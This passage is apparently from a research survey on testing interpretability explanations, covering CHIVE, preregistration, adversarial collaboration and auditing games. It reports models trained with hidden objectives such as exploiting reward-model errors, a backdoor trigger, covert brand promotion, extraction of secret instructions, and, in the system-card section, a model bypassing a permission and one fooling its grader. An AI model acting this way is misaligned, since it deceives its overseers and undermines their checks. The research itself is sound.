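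Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test tools that read a model's activations. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. Its explanations concern which part of a prompt caused a behaviour, not the model's internal computation. The researchers tested whether looking at the internals helps anyone predict the effect of an edit.

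### How CHIVE works

In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

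CHIVE finds and investigates such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. The main evaluation used 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that fixes how to count the behaviour from then on.
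3. An investigator agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and has another model count the behaviour.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and weakly supported investigations are dropped.

Karvonen and colleagues think many of the resulting explanations are partly wrong, so they score only predictions about the measured outcomes and don't use the explanations as correct answers. Each test item claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from edits the investigator itself had considered worth trying.

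The researchers then removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects did not reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

### Three tools that didn't help

A predictor agent read the original conversation and a claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times. The first, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary words. The third, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), listed the most active features with their descriptions. All three kinds of tool had helped researchers in earlier tests.

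The table gives each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for the claims without the quality filters. Allowing more queries didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

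Their main explanation is that the tools' outputs describe the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connect them. They checked 479 true claims and found that the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly named the edited factor as the cause for only three (0.6%). Reading its output at every token of the transcript raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but a reader could mostly get the same information from the transcript. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions changed the AUROC by 0.001.

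The predictors did use the outputs, which sometimes improved their predictions. In one case, Gemma had misread some decompiled code (code that a program has reconstructed from a finished application). The predictor first guessed that the surrounding code had caused the mistake. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about decompiling, so the predictor switched to the correct answer, that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the snippet alone.

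In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch streamer called "xqc" whom the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. But the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect when it was given the autoencoder's descriptions. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

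The earlier successes mostly came from models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk, such as keeping a secret word. Such a word can show up in the activations even though it isn't in the prompt, so the predictor only has to look for something out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually one of many visible details, and it is hard to tell which one matters.

The result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor could use them to approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also don't know the best possible score, since some outcomes may be unpredictable without running the edit. The tools may therefore have had less room to improve predictions than an AUROC of 0.81 suggests.

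The tools can be defended as a way to generate hypotheses, not to choose between them, but a tool should get little credit for a hypothesis that a model can guess without it. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated the prompts in its training data but not the responses. The researchers gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. However, there were only four cases, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

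They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly, even on conversations unlike those in their training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's changes as well as that model predicted its own. The results therefore gave no sign that the models were using privileged access to their own internals, which agrees with the doubts about introspection discussed earlier.

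### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses similar tools in the system cards for its new models. Karvonen and colleagues discuss in a blog post how much the CHIVE results should change readers' confidence in these system cards.

They point out that anyone with access to the model could have found CHIVE's answers by running the edited prompts. System cards use the tools mostly where no such check is available. CHIVE's behaviours were also fairly simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. A model that writes code to fool its grader may represent what it is doing more clearly, which would make the tools more useful. Still, it isn't encouraging that the tools failed to help when the cause was simple and checkable.

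System cards also often describe what a model believed. One reported that a model bypassed a permission and saw this as legitimate. This description of the model's state is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it thought the bypass was wrong, which is a counterfactual claim of the kind CHIVE tests. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as "suggestive evidence", and that researchers should ideally check them by changing the prompt or the activations.

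They also note that most case studies in system cards have no comparison with someone who only read the transcript. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much the tool added. Running it would take little work, and after CHIVE there is little excuse for leaving it out. The tools may still be worth using to flag a possible problem, such as a model concealing something, for an investigator to look into.

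### Fixing predictions in advance

CHIVE's predictors had to answer without seeing the outcome. Researchers who test their own explanations can impose the same restriction on themselves through preregistration.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a preregistration template for studies that treat language models like participants in a psychology experiment, but most of it carries over to model internals. Researchers record the exact version of the model, the full prompts, the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that would count as success. They also state which responses they will exclude, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A study of internals also needs to fix choices such as the layers and token positions, the method for building a direction, the strength of each intervention and the controls.

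Researchers usually need some data to make these choices. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied the layers at which language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks, then tested their predictions on 2,253 new cases.

The plan also needs a date that readers can trust. Most of these studies used git, a system that stores each set of changes to a project as a dated "commit". In *Natural Ungrokking*, a study of why models lose grammatical rules during training, Li and Sreedhar (2026) froze their plan under a named tag and added later changes as dated amendments. They have released the plan and the code that scored it. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a study of merged models, Zhu (2026) also stored a hash with each plan. A hash is a short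 string computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the string. A published hash can show that nobody has altered the plan since its publication, but not when the plan was written.

Some records are harder to check. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives a hash and the time of the freeze to the second, but discloses that this time is recorded only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. *LawKAN* (2026), a study of a new network design, refers to a dated internal journal that editors and reviewers can see on request. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), two successful predictions first appear in the same commit as their results, so readers can't tell from the repository which came first. The paper acknowledges this and bases no main claim on either prediction.

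Even a public repository is imperfect evidence, because a researcher can set a commit's date by hand. Vaccaro recommends registering the plan on an outside platform such as OSF Registries before collecting any data.

Preregistration allows unplanned analyses, but researchers have to label them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines how researchers score automatic descriptions of neurons and features, lists everything that was not preregistered. One item is an overlap between training and test data in a widely used tool, which the researchers found while copying its sampling method. No plan could have included this useful discovery. Li and Sreedhar give no pass or fail verdict to any analysis they thought of after seeing the results. They also trained extra copies of their networks that nobody has evaluated yet, so that they can test new ideas on data that did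 not inspire those ideas.

### The published records

Several of these papers list every prediction with its outcome, including the wrong ones:

| Study | Subject | Predictions | Held | Failed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Interference in merged models | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 partly right |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Sign errors in mathematics | 29 | 23 | 6 missed or nearly missed | None |
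| Li and Sreedhar | Rules lost during training | 42 | 22 | 12 | 8 could not be scored |
| *LawKAN* | A new network design | 130 | 83 | 29 | 14 in the right direction but too small, 4 not tested or inconclusive |

Zhu's 14 predictions come from the original study. Later follow-ups brought the total to 81.

These counts don't measure how often explanations are true. *LawKAN*'s list mostly concerns how well a design performs, and the other lists mix explanations with predictions about measurements. For example, one of Zhu's successes was the prediction that all the numerical checks would pass. The predictions also differ in how risky they are. Li and Sreedhar correctly predicted that a tiny amount of extra training evidence would not bring back a lost rule, but almost any explanation would have led to the same prediction. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*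 deals with this by marking which outcomes follow from the definitions regardless of the data and which the data could have contradicted.

Zhu also recorded a confidence for each prediction. Ten of these were numbers, averaging 60%. Five of those ten predictions held and one was partly right, so Zhu's confidence was about right. Zhu wrote only "high" for the other four predictions, of which two held and two were partly right. If more researchers recorded their confidence, readers could learn how far to trust those researchers' judgment about untested explanations.

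### An explanation of why merged models fail

Developers can sometimes combine two skills in one model by training a copy of it on each skill, then adding both sets of weight changes to the original. When the merged model works badly, a common explanation is that the two sets of changes interfere with each other.

Zhu measured interference by subtracting the original model's activations and the two separate changes from the merged model's activations. Suppose an activation is 1 in the original model, 3 after training on code and 2 after training on safety. The separate changes are 2 and 1, so the merged model would have 4 without interference. If it has 5, the interference is 1.

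The merged model's outputs showed about 20 times less interference when prompts were wrapped in a standard instruction format. Zhu had predicted, with 60% confidence, that the layers would also create less interference on wrapped prompts. They created more in all three training runs. Zhu's new explanation was that the wrapper keeps interference from reaching the output but doesn't stop the layers from creating it.

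This explanation was post hoc, so Zhu committed to a new prediction before testing it. The prediction was that removing the interference from the activations would change the output much more on plain prompts than on wrapped ones. The change was 13 times larger on plain prompts. But this test was fairly easy to pass, because the wrapped outputs showed so little interference to begin with that removing it could hardly have changed them much, whatever the reason for the low interference.

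Zhu tested the original explanation more severely. If interference makes merged models fail, removing it should repair them, so Zhu removed it from failed models of two sizes, with failures produced in two ways. None of the repairs met its preregistered criterion for success, even when Zhu removed the interference at every token position. The sum of the two separate changes was enough to break the model. In these failed models, the merging method that best preserved the model's abilities also had the highest measured interference, so a developer who relied on that measure would have chosen the wrong method. These results overturned the explanation for the failures Zhu studied.

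Zhu also gave a 55% probability that the amount of interference created by each layer was a real signal. That prediction failed too, because when Zhu repeated the calculation with more precise numbers, 75 to 90% of the measured interference turned out to be rounding error. Without this check, a researcher trying to explain the original figures would mostly have been explaining rounding error.

A prediction can also fail without refuting the explanation. Zhu predicted that if interference was removed early in the network, later layers would rebuild between 30% and 95% of it. The prediction failed because the later layers rebuilt about 99%, a stronger effect than Zhu had expected.

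### Why a model loses a rule it has learned

Li and Sreedhar trained small language models on web text. Early in training, one model learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and got 94% of such items right. Later it preferred "he" and scored close to zero, although the training text still contained evidence for the rule.

The researchers' explanation was that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough, and that otherwise a more common pattern replaces it, in this case the general preference for "he". The rule survived in every model they trained on simple children's stories, where sentences that support it are common, and in none of those they trained on web text.

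The two kinds of text differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the explanation by editing the stories. When they changed "she" to "he" after every girl's name, all three models lost the rule, as predicted. They got a similar result for the choice between "a" and "an". Replacing more of the correct uses of "an" with "a" steadily lowered accuracy from 96% to zero without harming unrelated skills.

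If frequency alone decides whether a rule survives, adding evidence for the rule to the web text should save it. Li and Sreedhar added evidence at up to three times the level found in the children's stories. They had predicted that the rule would recover, but it did not in any run. One objection was that much of the new evidence came after the model had lost the rule. They therefore amended their plan and ran a new experiment with all the evidence placed before that point. This did not save the rule either. One model followed the rule perfectly while the extra evidence lasted and lost it again afterwards.

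These failures narrowed the explanation by showing that increasing a rule's support isn't enough to save it, even though reducing that support can destroy it. Without the second experiment, the successful removals would have looked like strong evidence for the simpler claim that frequency alone determines whether a rule survives.

A more exact version of Li and Sreedhar's theory is still unresolved. In this version, what happens to a rule depends on the ratio of supporting to competing evidence. Both of its main predictions failed, but the program that counted the evidence missed all the girls' names in the web text, because the model splits those names into several tokens. The failure could therefore come from the theory or from the counting. A different way of counting fits the results better, but Li and Sreedhar found this after seeing the results, so they plan to test it on networks that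 nobody has examined yet.

They could not score eight of their predictions because a measurement or an edit failed a check they had set in advance. In one case, an edit meant to affect only pronouns also damaged the model's use of "a" and "an". The prediction about pronouns would have been correct, but they didn't count it. Some of the 12 failures were trivial. One missed by 0.008, and another predicted that a control would stop working, but the control worked throughout.

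### Finding a mechanism and changing it

Many researchers assume that knowing where a model makes a decision lets them change the decision by intervening there. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on sign errors in five models. In each model, the wrong sign usually became established in the last quarter of the layers. They then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that seemed to write the sign.

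The strongest intervention switched 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in Llama 3.3 70B on new calculus problems. In Phi-4 it switched only about 4% on both calculus and determinants, although Phi-4's decision was among the easiest to locate. The researchers had predicted this failure, but they had already studied Phi-4 on their first batch of data. Their prediction therefore mainly tested whether Phi-4's resistance would reappear in new cases, and didn't test their account of what causes it.

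Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers that always push towards minus are easy to steer, while layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen resist steering. Their results don't fit this well. Across both batches combined, the intervention switched 81% of the wrong minus signs in calculus for Llama, which they classify as a pure amplifier, but only 37% for Qwen, their clearest example of a model that always pushes towards minus. A better explanation may be that Phi-4 favours its chosen sign much more strongly, writing it across about 15 layers. In its determinant errors, the chosen sign typically led the alternative by 17.8 logits. But this also came from an exploratory analysis.

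The intervention also failed to separate errors from correct answers. In Llama, it turned 95% of correctly written minus signs in determinants into plus signs, so the direction represents "minus" rather than "mistake". A study that counted only repaired errors could easily have reported finding a direction for sign errors.

The researchers also explain away some of their six misses. They attribute Gemma's near misses to where they had agreed to measure, and note that an effect missing from one layer of Qwen appeared in the next. These explanations may be good, but they are also post hoc and would need a new test.

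### Pass marks that are too easy

A preregistered test can become almost impossible to fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four pass marks for a complete explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match. The explanation had to reproduce the network's outputs and weights, and predict the effects of patching and of ablating each component.

The explanation failed the test for outputs, with an error 1.74 times the limit. It passed the other three tests, but McCann explains that these passes mean very little, because the final version of the explanation was built from the network's own weights and was bound to match them. For the interventions, McCann had planned to use a quick approximation, but in three of five networks its predictions were negatively correlated with the real effects. The replacement method's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the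 real effects because the method is mathematically equivalent to the measurement it was supposed to predict.

The more informative test used the explanation of one network to predict effects in others trained on the same task. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the required 0.99. McCann then proposed that the networks do the same computation in different coordinates, as if someone had rotated their activations.

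This explanation also made sense of why an SAE trained on one network failed completely on another, where it did worse than always outputting the average activation. After McCann rotated the second network's activations to line up with the first's, the SAE worked almost as well as on its own network. The same happened with nine copies of a small Pythia language model. The strict pass mark was useful here because McCann couldn't call a correlation of 0.6 a partial success and stop investigating.

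Success in a simplified setting may not carry over either. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied why researchers disagree about whether different AI models come to represent the world in the same way. They proved theorems about when two models should agree. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the simple models that the theorems describe, where the proofs had already made success likely. Several of the predictions then failed in a harder test, on trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

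### Objections to preregistration

The economist John Horton and his colleagues argued in 2023 that it is hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that takes a dollar and 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes selective reporting worse, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report the one that worked. In a simulation with 2,430 versions of one experiment, some versions showed that language models have a human-like bias in estimating numbers, some showed no bias and others showed the reverse. Vaccaro's reply leaves out an advantage of cheap experiments, which is that a researcher who finds something by searching can usually write down a prediction and test it on new data the same day.

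Researchers can also cheat by running the experiment first and registering the plan afterwards. In Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose their earlier attempts and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, although a public record makes this riskier. The problem is worst for plans with private timestamps, since readers have to take the researcher's word for the date. Such plans can still stop an honest researcher from unconsciously adjusting an explanation to fit the results.

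Another worry is that fixed plans discourage discovery, since many important findings about AI began as surprises. Vaccaro answers that researchers can explore freely if they label the results, and that a surprise becomes more convincing when it passes a preregistered follow-up. Zhu's work went roughly this way, with a failed prediction leading to a new explanation and then a new test. Fixed plans still require researchers to plan more carefully and sometimes to report an analysis they no longer think is the best one.

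Vaccaro points out that publishing the code lets others reproduce the final version of an experiment but doesn't reveal the versions the researcher abandoned.

The most serious objection to preregistration in research on internals is that any single plan is arbitrary. A researcher who preregistered one of Noël's 36 pairs of introductions could have found that evaluation awareness rises with model size or that it falls, depending on the pair, and either result would have come from an honest test of her prediction. Vaccaro proposes preregistering a range of prompts, models and settings, together with a rule for combining the results. This takes more work, but it also forces the researcher to decide how general her explanation is meant to be.

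## Does it help to have opponents attack an explanation?

A researcher who preregisters a test still chooses it herself, and she may choose one that her explanation is likely to pass. Someone who believes a rival explanation would look for a test likely to refute hers. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design an experiment together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Neutral researchers often join them to collect and analyse the data.

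### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

The best-documented recent example comes from neuroscience. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, and researchers usually tested their own theory and argued that it was better than the others. "We are not incentivized to kill our own ideas," the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni told The New York Times (2025). In 2018 she and others began planning a joint test of two rival theories as the Cogitate Consortium.

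According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when certain brain areas, especially the prefrontal cortex at the front, broadcast information about it across the brain. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, four months before the consortium presented its results.

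In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 people with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their brains. The theories' supporters helped design the study, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the two groups in scanners, these teams refined their methods on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

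| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers decode what someone sees? | Best from the back of the brain, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | From the prefrontal cortex too | The kind of picture from both; the direction a face was turned reliably only from the back |
| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back tracked the duration; prefrontal sites responded at the start but not at the end |
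| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | The planned measure supported neither; an exploratory one found brief links to the prefrontal cortex |

The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing response when the picture disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern. Low sensitivity is unlikely to explain this, because the same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere, and many prefrontal electrodes responded when the picture appeared. For integrated information theory, the most serious problem was the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. This failure is easier to explain away, because the analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

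### The dispute over what the results meant

Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict and published each side's interpretation alongside their own. Supporters of integrated information theory counted the first two predictions as confirmed and suggested that sparse electrodes could explain why the third failed. They also objected that the neutral team had relaxed a preregistered rule for selecting electrodes, although Ferrante and colleagues report that a stricter selection gave similar results.

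*GNW theoretical framework*, a reply defending workspace theory, points out that several of the theory's predictions came true, including the response when a picture appears. It adds that the study couldn't test its most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because every picture was clearly visible. Ferrante and colleagues had chosen visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal.

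Outsiders had other complaints. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, thought the consortium hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience and argued that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. The psychologist Joel Snyder told *The New York Times* that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* accepts that the three predictions were new but considers them all peripheral to the theories.

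Because of the advance agreement, neither side could easily deny that one of its predictions had failed, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how to measure consciousness, treats both failures as real. But each side could still deny that its failure mattered much. The consortium had weighted the predictions by importance in advance, but that didn't stop a theory's defenders from saying that the most important ones weren't on the list. A stricter agreement would also record which part of its theory each side would give up if it lost.

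The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the most one can hope for is that other people change their minds. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) set out another test of the same two theories, this time in mice and non-human primates, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

### Could researchers do this for model internals?

One search of arXiv found no formal adversarial collaborations in interpretability. Researchers usually argue through separate papers, as they did over subspace patching. If they had agreed in advance how large the effect had to be to count as a finding, that would have settled one point in the exchange.

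The two sides also disagreed about the word "illusion", which is harder to settle with an experiment. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) proposes a five-step procedure, developed during a disagreement about the foundations of physics, for disputes that experiments can't readily resolve. The opponents first agree on what would count as progress and publish a joint result only if they achieve it.

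Cogitate took seven years and eight laboratories. Many experiments on small language models take hours, so time is a weaker reason to avoid adversarial tests in interpretability. Software may also help opponents choose an experiment. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), language-model agents each defend a theory of human cognition and propose experiments for which the theories predict different results. The system then runs the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right (the one with the highest expected information gain).

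The formality vector shows how this works. Suppose its three explanations are equally likely and each predicts the result of any experiment with certainty. The expected gain in bits is then

gain = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the probability of each possible result. Repeating the original experiment gains 0 bits, because all three explanations predict more refusals. Random vectors would raise refusals under only one of the three, which gives 0.92 bits. Testing random vectors and the wedding invitations together gives a different pair of results for each explanation, and therefore 1.58 bits, enough to identify the right one.

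So far, the system has analysed only simulated data generated by a known model of cognition. Such tests can show that the system finds the right theory when one of the agents is defending it, but in interpretability, as in neuroscience, all the rival theories may be wrong.

### Auditing games

Researchers can avoid that problem by building the right answer into a model. In an auditing game, one team secretly gives a model a property and a second team has to find it. The game is a positive control for the second team's methods.

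In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective. Three discovered it, using SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

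In each of the six rounds in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), a red team made two similar models, only one of which had an undesired property. A blue team then had to identify that model and its undesired property, sometimes with hints from the red team.

In the first round, the models were image classifiers. One of each pair had learned to label any image with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck, which it did 90.4% of the time. On ordinary images, the accuracy of the two classifiers differed by only 0.4% on average. The blue team's best method was to alter images slightly to cause errors, then compare how badly the two classifiers did. This identified the altered classifier 82% of the time, or 100% when the team looked only at trucks, but it never revealed the triangle.

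Other methods did worse. One that highlights influential pixels was right for 11 of 15 pairs, and one that compares the models' internals was right for 9 of 15. Someone guessing would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time and at least 9 right about 30%, so neither result is strong evidence that the method works.

The later rounds used language models, and the blue team learned most from their outputs. The team tricked one model into copying its secret instructions into a supposedly private scratchpad. Another model had learned to promote the detergent brand Tide, and it made up Tide-themed companies when the team chatted with it about relevant subjects. Ablation, gradient attribution and a method related to the SAE that compares two models all failed to explain that behaviour. In the last round, a strong hint led the team to compare how well two models predicted various phrases, and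 the team found that one of them had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter.

These games show that a team can pick out the altered model without being able to explain what is wrong with it. Researchers who use a game to test explanations should therefore score the two tasks separately.

### Agents that test their own explanations

A method that finds planted properties may still fail on natural ones, as seemed to happen with the tools in the CHIVE study. But finding a hidden quirk and predicting the effect of an edit are different tasks. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave the same agents both planted and natural circuits.

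Their main test used 84 small networks, each trained to follow a known program, so that the researchers knew the role of all 163 components in the circuits. Their system, HyVE, gives a language model a circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, the model does the following:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activity.
2. It proposes a role for the component.
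3. It designs an intervention, such as ablation or patching, and states which result would support or refute the proposal.
4. It runs the test and decides whether the proposal passed. If not, it tries again, with at most three proposals per component.

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Nobody had designed this circuit, so they used their own interventions to work out reference roles for its ten components.

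| Model running HyVE | Correct descriptions of what the whole built circuit does | Code that ran without errors | Soundness of the test plans (0 to 2) | Components correctly explained in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Not tested |

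Gemini was the best at describing the built circuits and by far the worst on the natural one. It often mistook signals correlated with the answer for causes of it. One natural circuit isn't enough to tell how often the ranking of methods changes between built and natural networks, but anyone who had chosen Gemini for its results on the built circuits would have got seven wrong explanations and two partly correct ones for the natural circuit.

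The agents usually proposed reasonable roles for components but found it harder to design and run good tests. In one successful case, an agent proposed that a component detects the letter "x". It planned to swap the component's activations between positions with and without an "x", and predicted that the output would change as if the letters had been swapped. In another case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words. It planned only to ablate one neuron, patch the component at the positions of spam words, and check whether performance fell, which couldn't show whether the component combines information.

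Testing improved the explanations. When Khan and colleagues skipped testing, the share of correct task descriptions fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. But a correct description doesn't prove that an agent tested it. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it which steps to follow. It described the tasks as accurately as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

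HyVE also has no opponent. The same model proposes a role, chooses the test and decides whether the proposal passed. A simple next experiment would be to have an agent that is rewarded for refuting the proposal choose the test and judge the result.

### Searching for counterexamples

Red-teaming an explanation means searching for inputs on which it should hold but doesn't. Lan and colleagues recommend this to catch explanations that seem right on the original data but fail on broader data. They also advise testing explanations on random samples, because otherwise authors can show only the examples that work.

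An explanation of a feature can be wrong in two ways. The feature may be active on text outside the description, like the coffee feature that was active on "coffin", or inactive on text the description covers, like the one that missed "ristretto". A critic needs to look for both errors, because a description as broad as "words" would pass a search for unexpected activity, and one as narrow as "the word 'espresso' at the start of a sentence" might pass a search for missing activity.

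An opponent can test inputs at random to estimate how often an explanation fails, or search for the worst failure. If a critic draws 300 random inputs to which the explanation should apply and all of them fit, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But the sample may miss a rare, serious failure. A search for the worst case is more likely to find it but gives almost no information about how common such cases are, so a critic who reports only the worst case can make a good explanation look useless.

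The researcher also has to say in advance where the explanation should apply, or she can answer every counterexample with an exception. If refusals stay low on the wedding invitations, the formality researcher might reply that she meant only formality in professional writing. That could be true, but it is a new post hoc explanation and needs its own test on professional texts that neither she nor the critic has used.

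### Attacking the score

When researchers judge explanations by an automatic score, a critic can ask whether a bad explanation could get a good score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* shows that, for some widely used tests, one can score an explanation without reading it.

In one of these tests, called fuzzing, a language model receives a description of a feature and short passages with some words marked. It decides whether the marked words fit the description. In the positive examples, the marks show where the feature is active. In the negative examples, the feature is inactive and random words are marked.

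The number of words marked in an example is a clue to whether it is positive or negative. In a positive example, the software that makes the examples marks only words on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its highest activity in that example. In a negative example, it marks as many words as are active at any level in an average positive example. Suppose a feature is typically active on four words but strongly active on only two. Positive examples then have about two marks and negative ones have four, so counting the marks is enough to tell them apart.

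The paper checked this on 500 features of GPT-2 Small. Accuracy here is the average of the share of positive examples accepted and the share of negative examples rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that counts marks, and is given the number of marks in the negative examples, scored 0.969. The language models given the descriptions scored 0.838. In a preregistered test on 500 other features, a rule that had to infer this number from the marks scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

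The language models weren't necessarily counting marks. They accepted positive examples with the telltale number of marks about as often as other positive examples. With the clue removed, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but a Llama model's score changed by only 0.001. Published rankings of explanations may therefore still be right, but the study shows that a score of 0.84 on these examples isn't, by itself, evidence that an explanation is good.

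The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which a score counts as evidence for an explanation only if it is higher than the score of every rule that ignores the explanation, and if a shuffled explanation doesn't also beat those rules. This standard can be met. On new passages without the position clue, one scoring model's predictions of a feature's activity had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when the model was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given a shuffled one.

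### Explanations that pass by reconstruction

The natural-language autoencoders in the CHIVE study come with a different score. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description. The score measures how closely the recovered activation matches the original, and users often take a close match as a sign that the description is faithful. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does.

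Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested how much the match depends on the individual claims in a description. The score was

score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Descriptions from a published verbaliser for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.84. Dingeto then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative. If the reconstructor relied on the claim, the score should have dropped. It fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of 1,517 claims.

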